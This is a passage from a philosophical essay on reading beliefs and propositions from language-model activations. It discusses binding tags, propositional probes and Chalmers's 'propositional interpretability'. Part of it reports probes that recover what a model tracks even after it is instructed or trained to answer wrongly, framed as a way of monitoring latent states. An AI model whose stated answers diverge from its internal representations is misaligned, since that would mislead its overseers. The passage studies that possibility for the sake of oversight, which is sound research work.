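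The tags don't seem to be specific to living somewhere. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the model's tags with tags from other tasks in passages about three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. The model was 71% accurate with tags from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with tags from the original task and 31% with random ones. So a tag seems to indicate that two items go together without specifying how they are related. They found such tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but a model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

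### Probes that return propositions

In a follow-up, *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read whole propositions from a model's activations. They used Tulu 2 13B and passages about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, so each passage contained six propositions. They used a set of probes to detect the names, countries, jobs and foods, then assigned each country, job and food to a name by measuring how well their tags matched.

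To find this measure, they first moved the tags of both pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then nudged the name's vector in a direction *x* and the country's in a direction *y*, and recorded the average probability *F*(*x*, *y*) of a correct answer, which starts at 0.5. The matrix of second derivatives,

*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*,

shows which pairs of directions restore the link. They kept the 50 most important dimensions out of 5,120.

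They trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. For comparison, they asked the model about each person. The table gives the share of passages for which each method got exactly the right six propositions. It also gives the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the true list and the method's list divided by the number in at least one of them.

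| Passages | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking the model: all six right | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

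When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the overlap on template sentences fell to 0.33. We would expect this from probes that find every word but get half the links wrong. For a text with six propositions, such probes would return three true ones and three false ones, so the correct list and the probes' list would share three of nine distinct propositions.

The last two rows suggest that a model can keep track of who lives where even when its answers about this are wrong. But when passages specified people's genders and jobs, the probes showed some of the same bias towards stereotypes as the model's answers, so part of the bias probably affects the links themselves.

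When Feng and colleagues swapped the 50-dimensional part of two names' vectors, the answers swapped too. This worked even in passages with three people, although they had found these dimensions using passages with only two. But their measure of matching didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third, and they think it may be too noisy for passages with more than two people.

### Later work on binding

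The tags may be like numbers. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a part of activation space that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and reports that changing activations there changes which attributes the model links to which entities. A model might mark Laura as the second person and Peru as the second country when it reads them, then link the two because their numbers match.

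Models can't rely on order alone in longer passages. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, retrieval by position works well for items near the beginning or end but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it goes with, and a reflexive one, which points to the item directly. Having several mechanisms makes it harder to say which vector carries the link, but it doesn't make the link indeterminate, because the mechanisms can all lead to the same pairing.

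Facts that change are a harder case. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used passages in which objects are moved in and out of boxes. Probes of Llama 3.1 70B's activations at the final word found no consistent record of where all the objects were. That information could still be spread over the activations at earlier words. The model may also compute what is in a box only when a question requires it, in which case it is unclear whether it represented a particular object as being in the box before the question was asked.

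### What a shared tag leaves out

Feng and colleagues' probes return propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), but they aren't designed to detect a representation of living in a place. In these passages a country is always where someone lives and a food is always what someone likes to eat, so the probes assign the relation based on the kind of word. If a passage said that Greg had never lived in Italy, similar probes might well still return LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The probes therefore don't solve Chalmers's problem about killing humans.

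The measure of matching is also symmetrical, so in "Greg admires Laura" it could link the two names but not show who admires whom. The roles in "Greg lives in Italy" are as easy to work out as those in Soames's "Socrates is human", because Italy can't live in Greg. A sentence like "Identity is different from difference" is a harder test, because the kinds of things involved don't reveal their roles. Feng and colleagues leave the encoding of roles to future work.

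Tsvetkov argues in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft still in progress, that these tags only associate concepts and don't combine them into a proposition. She says that putting the same label on two files doesn't merge them. She would want the network to form a single structured representation, for example by joining the vectors for Bob, living and Peru end to end. On her view, the researchers' probes assemble the proposition from parts the network keeps separate.

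She is right that the relation is missing. But the network also puts the parts together when it answers a question, as the exchanged tags show. Joining the vectors end to end would only produce a longer list. Soames's objection to ordered pairs applies here too, since a single vector with three parts doesn't represent Bob as living in Peru unless something uses it that way. If something does, the parts don't need to be in one vector, just as the words of a spoken sentence don't need to occur at the same moment.

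### A log of beliefs and goals

Knowing which propositions a system represents wouldn't tell us whether it believes them or wants them to be true. Belief and desire are examples of propositional attitudes, which are ways of being related to a proposition. Chalmers argues that we need to know both the propositions and the system's attitudes to them, and he calls the project of finding this out "propositional interpretability".

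Chalmers distinguishes this project from the interpretation of people by its starting point. Quine and Davidson let their interpreters use only behaviour, while Lewis let his use all the physical facts. Chalmers proposes computational interpretation, which starts from the algorithm a system runs, the states it is in, and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

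The practical goal is a running log of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record, in order, the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move wins, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Chalmers suggests that active attitudes like these are in the activations, while stored beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, are in the weights.

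Stored beliefs show why an association between words isn't enough for a proposition. Meng and colleagues altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when a prompt mentioned a tower in Rome and left the model to name it, the model didn't supply "Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could normally make the connection starting from either the tower or the city.

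### Too many propositions

Chalmers notes that a log could be infinite. If a system believes that the queen move wins, it arguably also believes that either the queen move wins or Peru is in Europe, and so on for every other alternative. He suggests recording only active attitudes, or the most important ones. Tsvetkov doubts that such filters will easily solve the problem. But the system could have all of these beliefs at once, so they make the log too long without making its content indeterminate.

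Tsvetkov also raises the problem that one activation vector may have several rival readings. Networks encode more features than they have neurons, so the directions for different features overlap, and a vector may point partly along many of them. It might then fit one belief about Greg, a different belief about Laura and a desire to travel. She argues that uncertainty about the concepts carries over to the propositions built from them, and that uncertainty about the attitudes adds to it. Three candidates each for the person, the country and the attitude would give 27 readings.

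This overstates the difficulty in two ways. First, a vector can point slightly along a direction without later layers responding to it. If changing Greg's tag changes only the answers about where Greg lives, a reading about travel plans doesn't explain the result. Second, labels have to work in combination, like the axioms of Davidson's truth theory, so a label for one country has to fit every proposition that mentions that country. The structure of propositions therefore makes some readings easier to exclude, although a reading that systematically permutes what the labels refer to would still pass.

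### Belief, goal or supposition

The attitude is harder to identify than the pairing. In the easy case of a thermostat, Chalmers is willing to say that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. We can tell the representation from the goal because the reading changes when the room's temperature does, whereas the setting makes the heater change that temperature. More generally, he says that a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

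A language model acts mainly by producing text, which makes the test less clear. Tsvetkov discusses a direction in activation space that controls whether a model refuses a request. This direction could be interpreted as a desire not to help or as a belief that the request is harmful, since either could lead to the same refusal. Later studies also suggest that several directions are involved.

Probes for goals face a further problem. To train a probe for beliefs about a board game, researchers can label each activation vector with the actual position on the board. Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious what the corresponding labels for goals would be.

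The passages about Greg don't show which attitude the model takes either. Greg is invented, so the model might be representing him as living in Italy, supposing it for the sake of the story, or recording it as something stated in the text. When the model is instructed to answer the opposite, its answers change but the links stay the same, so the state isn't simply a plan to say "Italy". To distinguish the other possibilities, researchers would need passages that present the same content in different ways, such as "Suppose Greg lives in Italy" and "Greg wants to live in Italy".

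Soames's notion of predication helps describe what such experiments would test for. Someone who asks whether Greg lives in Italy, supposes that he does, or denies it still predicates living in Italy of him. A probe that responded the same way to questions, suppositions and denials might detect predication well, though it would be poor at detecting belief.

### Whether matching tags is predicating

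The case for saying that the network predicates rests on how the network itself uses the links. An ordered pair needs a reader to supply a rule, but the network's later layers already treat the tags in one definite way without an interpreter, and the answers change when researchers swap the tags. Soames does not require predication to be deliberate or to involve language. The links also survive an instruction to give opposite answers, as predication would, which fits his account.

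Soames, however, explains how propositions represent by starting with agents who represent things as being some way. Finding that a network relies on a structure doesn't show that the network is such an agent. A machine could match the number on a cloakroom ticket with the number on a coat without representing the coat as belonging to anyone. A payroll program relies on rows that link names to salaries, but arguably the entries are about people only because of how the company uses them.

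The network's features may have content that doesn't depend on anyone's conventions, so the same reason isn't enough to dismiss it. If causes or training make one feature about Italy, then linking it to Greg could represent him as being in Italy. If they don't, the tags link items that represent nothing. The binding experiments therefore support an important part of the case for predication, that the system itself determines what goes with what, but the rest of the case depends on whether the linked features represent anything. Soames doesn't define predication, so his theory leaves open how much a system must do to count as an agent.

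### How Davidson and Quine would describe the finding

Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a passage when its answers agree with that passage, and call it "confused" when its answers fit no passage. They use these words only as shorthand and don't claim that the model has beliefs as people do. Their method is still close to Davidson's, since they work out what the model takes to be true by looking for a consistent account of its answers.

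Davidson could accept that the tags help explain how a model answers correctly, but they wouldn't determine what its words refer to. As with Wilt, we could reinterpret the feature for Greg as about his shadow and adjust the feature for Italy accordingly, and the tags would still match. Davidson might also deny that the model has thoughts, because on his later view thought requires responding to a shared world along with someone else, and here the model has only a text about people who don't exist.

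Quine would probably treat the label LivesIn as part of a translation manual. The researchers chose it because it fits the passages and answers, and for him any other label that fitted equally well would be just as correct. He would also deny that the tags determine meaning. If two networks gave the same answers to every question, one by matching tags and the other by another mechanism, he would compare them to his bushes clipped to the same shape and see no difference in what their words mean.
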